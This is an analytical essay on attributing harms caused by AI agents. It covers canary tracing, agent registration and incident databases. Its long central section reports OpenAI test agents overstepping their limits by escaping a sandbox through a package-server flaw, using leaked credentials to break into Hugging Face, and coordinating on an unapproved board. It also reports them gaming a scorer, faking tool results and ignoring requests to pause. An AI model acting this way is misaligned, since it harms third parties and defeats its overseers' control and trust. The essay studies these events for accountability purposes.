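If the statement about hosted models was true, GitHub's abuse team could probably have traced the agent's owner with the help of model companies. The agent checked GitHub for mentions on a schedule, so the team could have posted a comment containing a harmless-looking code for the companies to search for. According to the operator, nobody tried to filter what the agent read, so a search for the exact string would have been enough. Because the operator rotated models, the team would have had to ask several companies, but only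 the one whose model read that comment would have found the code.

Shambaugh's original rejection might have worked as a canary after the fact. Chocron and colleagues accept any text as a canary if it is long enough and unique within the window. Few other people can have been feeding his comment to a model in the minutes after he closed the request, but a week later thousands may have been asking chatbots about the story.

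A match would have led from a GitHub account to a billing account, which is closer to a person but still not a person. Storm-2139's customers ran on other people's keys, and a reseller that passes on requests from many customers would show up as a single account holder. The method also fails in several other situations:

- Operators who run a model on their own hardware leave no provider logs.
- A provider may refuse to search, keep no logs, or be in a country where the authority has no standing.
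- Some agents can't be contacted directly, and then the authority has to guess where they will go next and plant canaries there in advance.

Shambaugh worried in particular about open models on personal computers, where even a perfectly cooperative industry could not help.

Ordinary detective work is still possible, and Chocron and colleagues concede that existing methods are sufficient for individual incidents. They argue that the problem is the volume of incidents, because each one now needs a separate investigation across several organizations.

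The search also puts privacy at risk. An authority could find a harasser's agent by planting a signal on a web page and asking who read it, but a government could do the same on a dissident website to learn whose AI assistant had visited. Chocron and colleagues require authenticated requests, audits and a legitimate legal basis, and other customers' text stays with the provider. These safeguards depend on the provider being willing and able to refuse a government's request. Providers also have to keep searchable logs of everyone's sessions for at least a short time.

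### Identifiers and registration

The alternative is to identify the agent before anything goes wrong. Shambaugh called for rules on AI identification, operator liability and traceable ownership, which platforms would have to enforce. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues had already proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that people dealing with it could use to look up relevant information. They thought the case for this was strongest in high-stakes settings, such as services that let AI systems make payments, which may not include suggesting code for a charting library.

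An instance identifier would distinguish the running agent from its persona file. But Rathbun's sessions started afresh and its models changed, so victims would need a more durable identifier to connect the attack with the later apology. Shambaugh would have benefited most from a link between the account and a working contact for someone who could switch the agent off. That person's name would not necessarily need to be public.

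Moltbook already had a simple way to link agents to owners. *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* explains that a new agent received a verification code, which its human owner had to post on X to claim it. This is nearly the same test that Shambaugh set for Rathbun's owner, and it too proves only that someone controls another account. It also did little to limit registrations. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts because the site had no rate limits. When registering takes so little effort, a register can have many entries and still contain little information that would help a victim.

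A stronger system would check owners' identities, but this would make it harder to speak anonymously. People have good reasons to publish under a false name, including fear of an employer, a government or an online mob, and some of them will use agents to write, translate or post. A register of their legal names could leak, or a court could order its disclosure. A sealed register would reduce this risk. The public would see only a pseudonymous identifier and a way to reach the owner, and the name would be released only through legal process. Shambaugh's offer to hear from the owner anonymously suggests that victims can get some of what they need without learning the owner's name.

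Malicious operators are a harder problem because they can decline to register and have their agents pose as people. A website that wants to exclude unregistered agents then has to check that every user who isn't a registered agent is human. Most of the burden would fall on people who don't run agents, and anonymous users would have the most to lose. Matplotlib can reasonably ask more of its contributors because it chooses whose code to accept and somebody has to understand that code. The same demand would be much harder to justify for everyone who wants to post a comment or keep a blog.

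Registration would still reach some operators who are careless but not malicious. If Rathbun's operator told the truth, they were one of these. They gave the agent separate accounts and let it be recognizable as an AI, so they might have filled in a contact form if GitHub had required one. Shambaugh could then have asked them to stop the agent on the first day. Tracing through a provider reaches some operators who would never register, and registration could reach willing operators who run their own models. An operator who runs a model at home and refuses to register escapes both.

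## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, an intrusion nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents escaped an isolated test environment through a flaw in the software that supplied them with packages, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. Their operator was unknown at first, but unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, who never gave a name, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

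OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to break into a practice target through one specified weakness. It had told them to hack these targets, but not Hugging Face. OpenAI developed, operated and hosted the models, so it held most of the records that investigators lacked in other cases. Even so, people disagree about who or what carried out the attack.

### Two inquiries into one intrusion

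| Date | Step toward attribution |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face reports an autonomous attacker, doesn't know which model it used, and says it has told the police |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| July 19 | An internal alert leads OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

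These dates mostly come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on an earlier OpenAI talk, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on July 16. Either way, OpenAI made that contact as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

The July 19 alert reported unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and the staff who investigated it saw no connection to Hugging Face. They found that the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account.

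This was ordinary indicator matching, and no single match would have been enough to attribute the intrusion. The agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where other intruders could have found them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two revoked credentials were among these, and it concluded from them only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The Organization 1 account belonged to an uninvolved user whose credentials had leaked, so other intruders could have used it too. The server name was probably the rarest trace, but the agents were also attacking that server, which was OpenAI's, so a Hugging Face analyst who saw the name could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was another victim.

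OpenAI's logs established who was responsible because they tied the activity to particular test runs. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder did on its servers, but it couldn't see which model was choosing the commands or who had started it. An outside investigator might eventually have identified the source, since Hugging Face had the server name, but would still have needed OpenAI to confirm what was running behind it.

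Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure included no addresses, accounts or server names that other companies could search for. If it had included OpenAI's server name, somebody at OpenAI might have recognized it the next day. Instead, the companies made the connection because OpenAI happened to ask for some credentials to be revoked.

### Hugging Face's first account

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described an intrusion run "end to end" by an autonomous agent system, with many thousands of actions spread over short-lived environments. It also said the system appeared to be built on a harness for security research, which was close, since the agents were taking a security test.

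Hugging Face said it didn't know which model was involved, but suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions. In fact, OpenAI was running its own models with some safeguards turned off, which few people outside OpenAI would have considered a likely explanation.

When OpenAI came forward, its account seemed to conflict with Hugging Face's. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials, whereas Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The later reports show that the two accounts are compatible, because the agents used credentials to upload the dataset.

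Hugging Face also wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary", and said the case matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been predicting. Security staff use these words for whoever is behind an intrusion, but they implied that somebody had chosen Hugging Face as a target. The evidence available on July 16 would have fitted a criminal with a tool like exploit_agent as well as it fitted what had actually happened. The wording did not harm the response, because the steps the company took made sense whoever was responsible. It revoked credentials, rebuilt servers and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI.

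After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. If Hugging Face had described the incident on July 16 as an "intrusion by an unidentified agent system", the description would have been just as useful to defenders, and the company would not have had to revise it five days later.

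### A company, two models or 700 agents

Reports disagreed about how many attackers there were. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned only one model in its headline, although OpenAI had said there were several. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* counted "two autonomous OpenAI agents", one for each model. Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, attributes about 17,600 recovered actions to a single "agent".

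The best count comes from an outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the reviewers work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had never approved, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. An agent here means one copy of a model working on one task, in its own environment and with its own computing budget.

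| Possible actor | Number | What this choice helps explain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | Who set up the tests and could stop them | Why the agents turned to Hugging Face |
| Models | 2 | Tendencies that many agents shared | Why most runs took no part |
| Agents in the attack | About 700 | Which run took which step | Who was responsible for the runs |
| The "collective" | 1 | How discoveries spread | Agents that refused or got in each other's way |

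About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sold to the public. OpenAI's first announcement named only Sol and called the internal model a "pre-release model". OpenAI corrected this a week later, saying it had never meant to release the internal model. Readers of the first version could easily have concluded that a product they were using, or soon would be, had done most of the hacking.

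Another problem with blaming the models is that the same model was much more dangerous in one setup than in another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that week, but only about 1,200 found the message board. Many of those had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join in. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and instructions from its public products.

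Counting agents is more precise, but their identities were not stable either. One agent, PHASEONE10841, started the main message board. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes. The second agent then assigned work to others for days. An analyst would count one coordinator when tracking the role but two when tracking the runs.

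Names on the board weren't reliable at first, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them posted keys. Signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, which is better evidence than a shared name, but one agent accepted a signature without checking it.

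The agents were in some ways better organized than Scattered Spider. Some coordinated the attack and assigned separate parts of it to others, and the agents had conventions for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE10841's successor. OpenAI calls the whole group an "automated agent collective", and the agents wrote of a "swarm" and a "collective".

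Those words are reasonable for the coordinated work, but they can also make the agents seem like a single actor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part in it, but some declined. One wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical" and "We won't." Another suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the plan after a third vetoed it as social engineering. Writing "the swarm decided" would misdescribe these agents, just as "Scattered Spider decided" would misdescribe most people in the Com.

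### Shared tools without a shared plan

On July 19, agents running a third OpenAI model broke into the company's package server using a signing key and code that earlier agents had left there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this happened in a separate test run. The later agents could use the key and code without having communicated with the agents that left them.

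An analyst comparing the break-ins would find the same private key, code and server. Traits this rare would normally be strong evidence of a link, but the key and code were on a server that thousands of agents could read. They therefore showed that the agents had worked in the same place, not that they had a common plan.

Similar habits didn't prove contact between agents either. Two agents on the message board came up with the idea of a personal mailbox about five hours apart, and the reviewers believe neither copied the other. PHASEONE10841 also set up its board without knowing that other agents had started one a few hours earlier.

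The hardest case dates from May 26, when agents in what OpenAI calls an unrelated research project found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials. The agents used the credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site, and one agent set up a relay there for reaching other websites. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. But an analyst at Hugging Face who found traces of both would probably have taken the May activity for reconnaissance, because both incidents had the same victim, involved exposed credentials, and led back to OpenAI.

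Training may have created a different kind of connection. OpenAI says it trained the internal model while agents had an unapproved message board and internet access. Training sometimes rewarded such behavior, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. OpenAI had erased the old messages by then, so the agents could have kept the habit without any earlier plan. The closest human parallel is probably Scattered Spider's teams, which Group-IB thinks had the same teachers.

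Whether May and July belong in one cluster depends on the question, as Caltagirone and colleagues would expect. Both belong if Hugging Face wants to know how often OpenAI's agents used its systems without permission. But if the question is when the July attack began, the May activity should stay out unless better evidence turns up.

### Where OpenAI and the outside reviewers differ

OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to late July, while Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at July 7 to 13. OpenAI set the scope of their review and could remove non-public information. The reviewers took no payment, however, and say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they noted it. They did not examine the May activity, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. The review therefore provides no evidence for OpenAI's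 statement that May and July were unconnected.

The accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI (2026) said in its July 21 announcement that the models had targeted Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many already knew their task was impossible, and the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the secret code, or "flag", meant to prove a successful break-in. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it.

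The reviewers had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. The reviewers had no time to check these labels carefully and believe the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's later account also discusses the scorer but still calls looking up solutions a main cause. The difference is small, but analysts could read the agents' reasoning and still did not fully agree on what the agents were after.

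The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's scorer didn't read the transcripts and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Investigators often look for suspects by asking who benefited from an attack. Nobody benefited from this one, and no outsider could have guessed that the agents did it because they were mistaken about a scoring program.

The transcripts are also imperfect evidence. About 7% of those the reviewers examined contained tool results that the agents had faked. The fakes they found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' findings unless they were reading different records. Provider records are less trustworthy when the suspected agent can write to them, which was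 not a concern with GTG-1002's operators.

The three reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyze about 1,300 transcripts because there was too much material for them to read themselves. They say they can't rule out that Sol misled them, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Their total of 700 attackers is still the best available, but it depends partly on Sol's analysis.

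### Intent without an order

The evidence that no human ordered the intrusion is much stronger than in the Rathbun case, where outsiders saw only what the operator chose to publish. Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' instructions, which told them to use only the specified weakness. The agents' reasoning also suggests that nobody ordered the attack. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on, noting that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

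If a person had written that, a prosecutor could use it to show they knew they were doing wrong. Because an agent wrote it, it is mainly evidence about the operator, OpenAI. The limits were clear enough for the agent to repeat them, so OpenAI's staff probably hadn't given permission by accident.

Agents did give orders to one another, however. OpenAI describes one that paused because its task didn't cover Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. No human was in command, and the second agent had no authority to give that order, but an investigator who saw only those messages might reasonably conclude that somebody was in command.

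The standard threat records don't fit this case well. OpenAI apparently lacked the malicious intent that STIX requires of a threat actor, and the agents aren't people or organizations. An intrusion set doesn't fit either, because no organization orchestrated the attack. The Diamond Model works better because an analyst could enter the agents as the adversary and leave the adversary customer blank to show that there was none, rather than that the customer is still unknown.

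Harm without malicious intent can still be someone's fault. Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. But Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, even if he didn't expect so much damage, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet. A reader replied to Schneier that the case looked more like recklessness and that intent would be harder to prove. Recklessness seems the better description if OpenAI's staff knew the containment was failing.

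Schneier also imagined the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model and thought it would have caused an international crisis. Investigators would have had a Chinese company's server name, stolen credentials and private source code, which would have looked like espionage. The explanation that the agents had only been cheating on a test would have sounded absurd, although it was true of OpenAI's agents. The transcripts and the outside review are the main reasons to believe OpenAI, and a company that refused to share such records would struggle to convince anyone.

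### California's complaint

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the intrusion "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and "entirely foreseeable". It mentions the hundreds of agents but treats the intrusion as OpenAI's own act.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly developed dangerous models without enough protection, making the company a public nuisance. Neither allegation requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and up to 100 "Does" as defendants,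 but no employee.

OpenAI's own report provides some support for the claim that the attack was foreseeable:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, staff investigating an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped.
- On July 5, staff found that someone or something had taken over the package server. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed two days later.

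OpenAI replies in the report that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. This plausibly explains how a large company could miss something that some of its employees had seen, but it is weaker as a defence, because the company is responsible for getting warnings to the people who can act on them. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that no such monitoring was running on these tests.

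Still, "entirely foreseeable" overstates this evidence. By the end of June, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would get out again, but less reason to expect that hundreds of them would cooperate against another company using flaws nobody had known about. A court may not require OpenAI to have foreseen those details to find that it should have stopped the tests.

California and OpenAI also disagree about how OpenAI found out. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's timeline partly supports each version. Its staff knew by July 19 that agents were misbehaving on its own systems, but they learned only from Hugging Face's answers the next day that the same activity had reached another company.

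California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that the company has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. In July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion. That could be consistent with 80 smaller losses of control, but the number means little without a definition of "loss of control", since the Hugging Face intrusion might count as one or as one for each of the 700 agents.

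OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents in testing. The fact that other labs share the problem is a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it doesn't help OpenAI much against a claim that the incident was foreseeable, because a company has more reason to guard against a problem that all its competitors have too.

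### "Rogue" and other names for what happened

OpenAI's announcement described an "unprecedented cyber incident" during an evaluation and did not use the word "rogue". The next day, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word to the company, and Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* presented it as an admission.

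"Rogue" is partly accurate, because the agents broke their instructions and many of them wrote that they were doing so. But the word suggests a single machine that turned on its makers, when there were many agents, and it leaves out the people who set up the tests. It also makes the incident sound like bad luck. Bonta objects to it for that reason, and complains of "science fiction fantasies" that OpenAI's own statements helped evoke. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) uses the word in its headline, in quotation marks.

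*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) restores the company's name to the description of the attack. "Accidental" is fair to OpenAI's staff, who didn't want the attack, but it is a strange word for agents that spent days looking for a way in. It also takes a position on fault, which California has now asked a court to decide. By contrast, the complaint's phrase, "OpenAI's attack", would lead a reader who knew nothing else to assume that OpenAI had meant to do it.

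An actor label would have been worse than any of these. If Hugging Face had named its unknown intruder on July 16, OpenAI's announcement would have made the name unnecessary within a week, but other companies might still be matching new intrusions to it. "Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so" is longer, but it identifies the operator without implying that OpenAI ordered the intrusion, and it will remain accurate whatever the court decides.

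## What incident databases record about actors, and what they should record

The Hugging Face intrusion has entries in at least two incident databases, public collections of records of harms or near-harms involving AI systems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists OpenAI as a developer and deployer of the system that did the harm. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental organization's monitor, attributes the attack to the system's "malfunction" during testing. Both descriptions are defensible, but they could lead readers to different conclusions about whether the company or a faulty system was to blame. Researchers use such entries to count incidents and look for trends, so a careless record of who was involved can remain in use after the news stories it came from are forgotten.

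### Five databases

Human editors write the AI Incident Database's records from news stories, court filings and company statements. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. The incident numbers have since passed 1,600.

The OECD's monitor uses software to collect news stories, summarize them and give a reason for treating each event as an incident or a hazard. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk and cause. An earlier version covered roughly 1,200 incidents.

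The other two are narrower. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) covers cyberattacks where someone has stated or credibly suspected that AI was used, and had 289 entries from 240 sources on November 17, 2026. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe 487 records about AI agents, ending on September 5. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates, and required a working link and a word-for-word quotation for every record. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve any support for them.

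| Database | Who fills in the records | What they contain about actors | Doubt and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | Developers, deployers and harmed parties | "Alleged" and "reportedly"; dated notes; companies' responses |
| OECD monitor | Software | Any actor in the generated title or summary | A notice that AI wrote the summary |
| MIT tracker | A language model | Whether someone caused the harm on purpose; a "Malicious actors" category | Spot checks and a warning about errors |
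| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Its maintainers | Outside labels in some entries' names; how much the AI did | Three evidence grades; a form for corrections |
| Agent Incident Registry | One curator and a second reviewer | Whether the agent acted, and whether there was an adversary | Explicit unknowns; a flag for debatable cases |

Kumar and colleagues had planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data. Such a process would be useful because the employer sells security products for agents and so has an interest in what counts as an agent failure.

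The AI Incident Database's cautious wording protects both the editors and the people they name, but it doesn't distinguish strong claims from weak ones. In late November, the editors still listed OpenAI's role under "Alleged", four months after OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. An anonymous accusation on a forum would get the same label. The editors' notes are more informative. One explains that they inferred the incident date, July 11, from Hugging Face's description of a weekend intrusion.

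The fields that software would use for counting are less accurate. They list OpenAI, "Large language model developers" and "AI agent system developers" as developers, so a program would count three developers instead of one. They list only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties, although one of the record's 12 reports, from Reuters, is about a compromised customer of another company, Modal Labs. The list of systems still includes an "unidentified pre-release OpenAI model", a description that OpenAI corrected in July.

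Automated entries can also remove doubt in the original source. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002, but OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) presents it as fact in its title. The monitor's format requires the software to justify calling an event an incident, which it did here by pointing to confirmed breaches, but does not require it to justify calling the hackers Chinese.

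### Unknown attackers with pages of their own

The AI Incident Database treats every party in a record as an "entity" and gives it a page listing all the records in which editors used the same name. This works well for a specific name like OpenAI, but badly for a placeholder.

The AI Incident Database's *Unknown threat actors* entry groups a 2025 phishing campaign that misused Gamma, a presentation tool, with a set of malicious OpenClaw add-ons from 2026. Nothing in the summaries suggests that the same people were involved in both. The *Cybercriminals* entry includes a $35 million bank fraud from 2020 that used a cloned voice and a sextortion campaign that used a Tennessee meteorologist's likeness. The *Malicious actors* entry includes a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, false images of Hurricane Helene, and a program that spammed small businesses' websites.

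These pages have the same layout as a real company's page, with a name at the top and a list of "incidents involved as deployer" below. This layout makes the incidents look like the work of a single actor, though the editors don't claim that one gang was responsible for all of them.

In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, comparing two missing values does not return true, because two unknown values may well be different. An editor who types "unknown threat actors" into the name field of two records bypasses this rule. The text is identical, so the software treats the actors as one party.

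The database also lists one party as several, as it did with Storm-2139. The people behind the Gamma campaign appear as "Unknown threat actors", "Unknown threat actors leveraging Gamma" and "Unknown AiTM phishing campaign actors" (AiTM is a method of intercepting logins).

The second of those names is the best, because it specifies which unknown people are meant and won't match anyone else by accident. Editors could go further and use a form such as "unidentified actor in Incident 1068". They could record "unknown" as a separate value, so researchers could still find every incident with an unidentified attacker without landing on a page that looks like a profile.

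The database also has entity pages for invented names. It lists "MCTO3001" as a deployer in a record of phishing that impersonated Australian government services, giving it the same status as a named government or company. The entity page doesn't show whether MCTO3001 is a person, a team or an analyst's grouping.

In the MIT tracker, "Malicious actors" is a category of risk. In the tracker's earlier version, this category contained 426 incidents, 329 of them in a subcategory for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. MIT's summary described 57% of the incidents from 2025 as "attributed to malicious actors". Here "attributed" means that a language model chose the category after reading news reports, whereas a threat analyst would take it to mean that somebody had investigated who was responsible. According to MIT AI Risk Repository, the model's classifications match expert consensus about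 as well as two experts' classifications match each other. That level of agreement is respectable for sorting incidents, but it doesn't make the category evidence about any particular attacker.

### Four operations in one record

In April 2025, Anthropic published a report on several cases of misuse it had detected the month before. One operation ran more than 100 social media bots as a paid service. Another tested leaked passwords for security cameras, a third was a recruitment scam aimed at Eastern Europeans, and in the fourth a novice developed sophisticated malware. The AI Incident Database puts all four in one record, Incident 1054, so the incident it records is in effect the report's publication.

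The record lists "Malicious actors", "Cybercriminals" and "Influence-as-a-service operators" among the deployers, and job seekers and camera owners among the harmed parties. These lists are separate, so the record does not link the camera owners to whoever tested the passwords.

This causes more trouble in Incident 1201, which covers the August 2025 report that introduced GTG-2002. The deployers include the government of North Korea, because Anthropic also reported on North Korean schemes to obtain IT jobs. The harmed parties include emergency services and religious institutions, which were among GTG-2002's targets. The database's incident pages combine the two lists into one sentence, in which the listed deployers deployed an AI system "which harmed" the harmed parties. A reader could conclude that North Korea had extorted religious institutions, which Anthropic never alleged.

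Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper before Incident 1054, but some of their reasons for keeping broad records probably apply to it. Editors depend on what others publish, and journalists often merge separate events into one story without the details that separate records would need. Some disinformation campaigns have no clear beginning or end. The editors made a separate record for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, because there was enough reporting about it, but they cover other Russian campaigns in broad records.

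Popular AI systems also create a problem that Paeth and colleagues call multiplicity, in which one system harms many people in nearly the same way. The database handles this with "variants", which are incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. Editors can attach variants to the first record instead of writing thousands of new ones. This approach would suit the Grok images. But if two strangers attacked different banks with ARTEX, their attacks might also qualify as variants, so variant status should never count as evidence of a common actor.

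These are good reasons to merge incidents when the sources don't separate them, but Anthropic's report described four separate operations. *AI Hacking Incidents* has separate entries for the camera passwords, the recruitment fraud and the novice's malware, but not for the bot network, which was probably outside its scope. The same report therefore adds one incident to the first database and three to the second.

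### What the evidence grades measure

*AI Hacking Incidents* is more explicit about doubt than the older databases. Its 289 entries break down as follows:

- **Evidence that attackers used AI:** 146 confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected.
- **How much the AI did:** in 25 it ran on its own, in 67 it was semi-autonomous and in 197 it assisted a person.
- **Independent publishers:** 57 entries have two or more, 201 have one and 31 are known only through an incident database.

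"Confirmed" means a model provider, victim, government or primary investigator has stated that AI was used and has evidence such as account records or recovered prompts. "Strong" means a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from evidence such as code comments that look machine-written. "Suspected" covers thin or second-hand evidence, including an attacker's own boast.

These grades apply to the use of AI, so they don't measure how well the attacker has been identified. GTG-1002 would meet the definition of "confirmed" because Anthropic had records of Claude being used. The claim that a Chinese state group was behind it would need its own grade, which should be lower on the public evidence. A reader who sees "confirmed" beside an entry named after a state-backed group could easily apply the word to both claims.

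About 70% of the entries have only one independent publisher, so if that publisher named the wrong actor, there may be no second account to reveal the mistake. The 31 entries known only through an incident database have even weaker support, because the databases copy from one another. The MIT tracker is built entirely on AI Incident Database reports, and Kumar and colleagues relied on that database's summaries for some events outside the English-speaking world.

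AI did at least part of the attack work in 79 of 177 entries for 2026, up from 13 of 80 for 2025. The maintainers caution that their counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Investigators have also become more interested in autonomous attacks, which could explain some of the rise.

Kumar and colleagues handle doubt about the agent's role better than anyone else here. They ask whether the agent acted, was itself the target, gave advice that a person acted on, or only produced a response in a test. They marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable. Of the 380 records in which they judged the agent had acted, 33% involved real harm. To show how much that share depends on contested judgements, they reassigned the debatable records to make it as low as possible, then as high as possible, which gave a range of 27% to 42%.

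The registry also allows for incidents without an adversary. In 81 records, a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm, and 34 of those (42%) had no adversary. A database that required a threat actor could not record those 34 accurately. The records come from a selection of public reports, so these figures don't show how often agents fail in general.

### What reports and laws ask for

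Public reports about agents usually lack the material that would best explain the agents' behavior, such as the user's instructions, the agent's written reasoning and its browsing history. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose tracing an incident to three kinds of cause. System factors include training, standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request.

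This scheme is for finding causes, but it would also help with attribution. Suppose an agent emails a customer's private data to a stranger. The operator may have told it to, an outsider may have hijacked it with instructions hidden in a web page (a prompt injection), or it may have misread an innocent request, so that nobody intended the leak. The customer would see the same leak in each case.

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Some of this would go into the incident report, and developers and deployers would keep the rest and provide it on request. In the MJ Rathbun case, logs kept by the model companies could have shown whether anyone had told the agent to attack Scott Shambaugh, even after the operator deleted the machine the agent ran on.

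Laws mostly specify who has to report. According to Paeth and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires developers and deployers of systems involved in "serious" incidents to notify national authorities, and a 2024 Colorado law put a similar duty on developers and deployers over algorithmic discrimination. Neither duty, as they describe it, includes identifying a malicious user. Ezell and colleagues write that a draft EU code of practice for general-purpose AI called for the "chain of events" and a root cause analysis, but the EU had not explained how to do that analysis or what information to use.

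Such reporting duties work best for identifiable companies. An anonymous extortionist won't file a report, and the model's developer may not know that an incident happened. If the law requires reports to name only the developer and deployer, the official record could list those two companies and omit the person who ordered the attack. Asking the companies to name a culprit could be worse, because they might guess, or blame a user to protect themselves.

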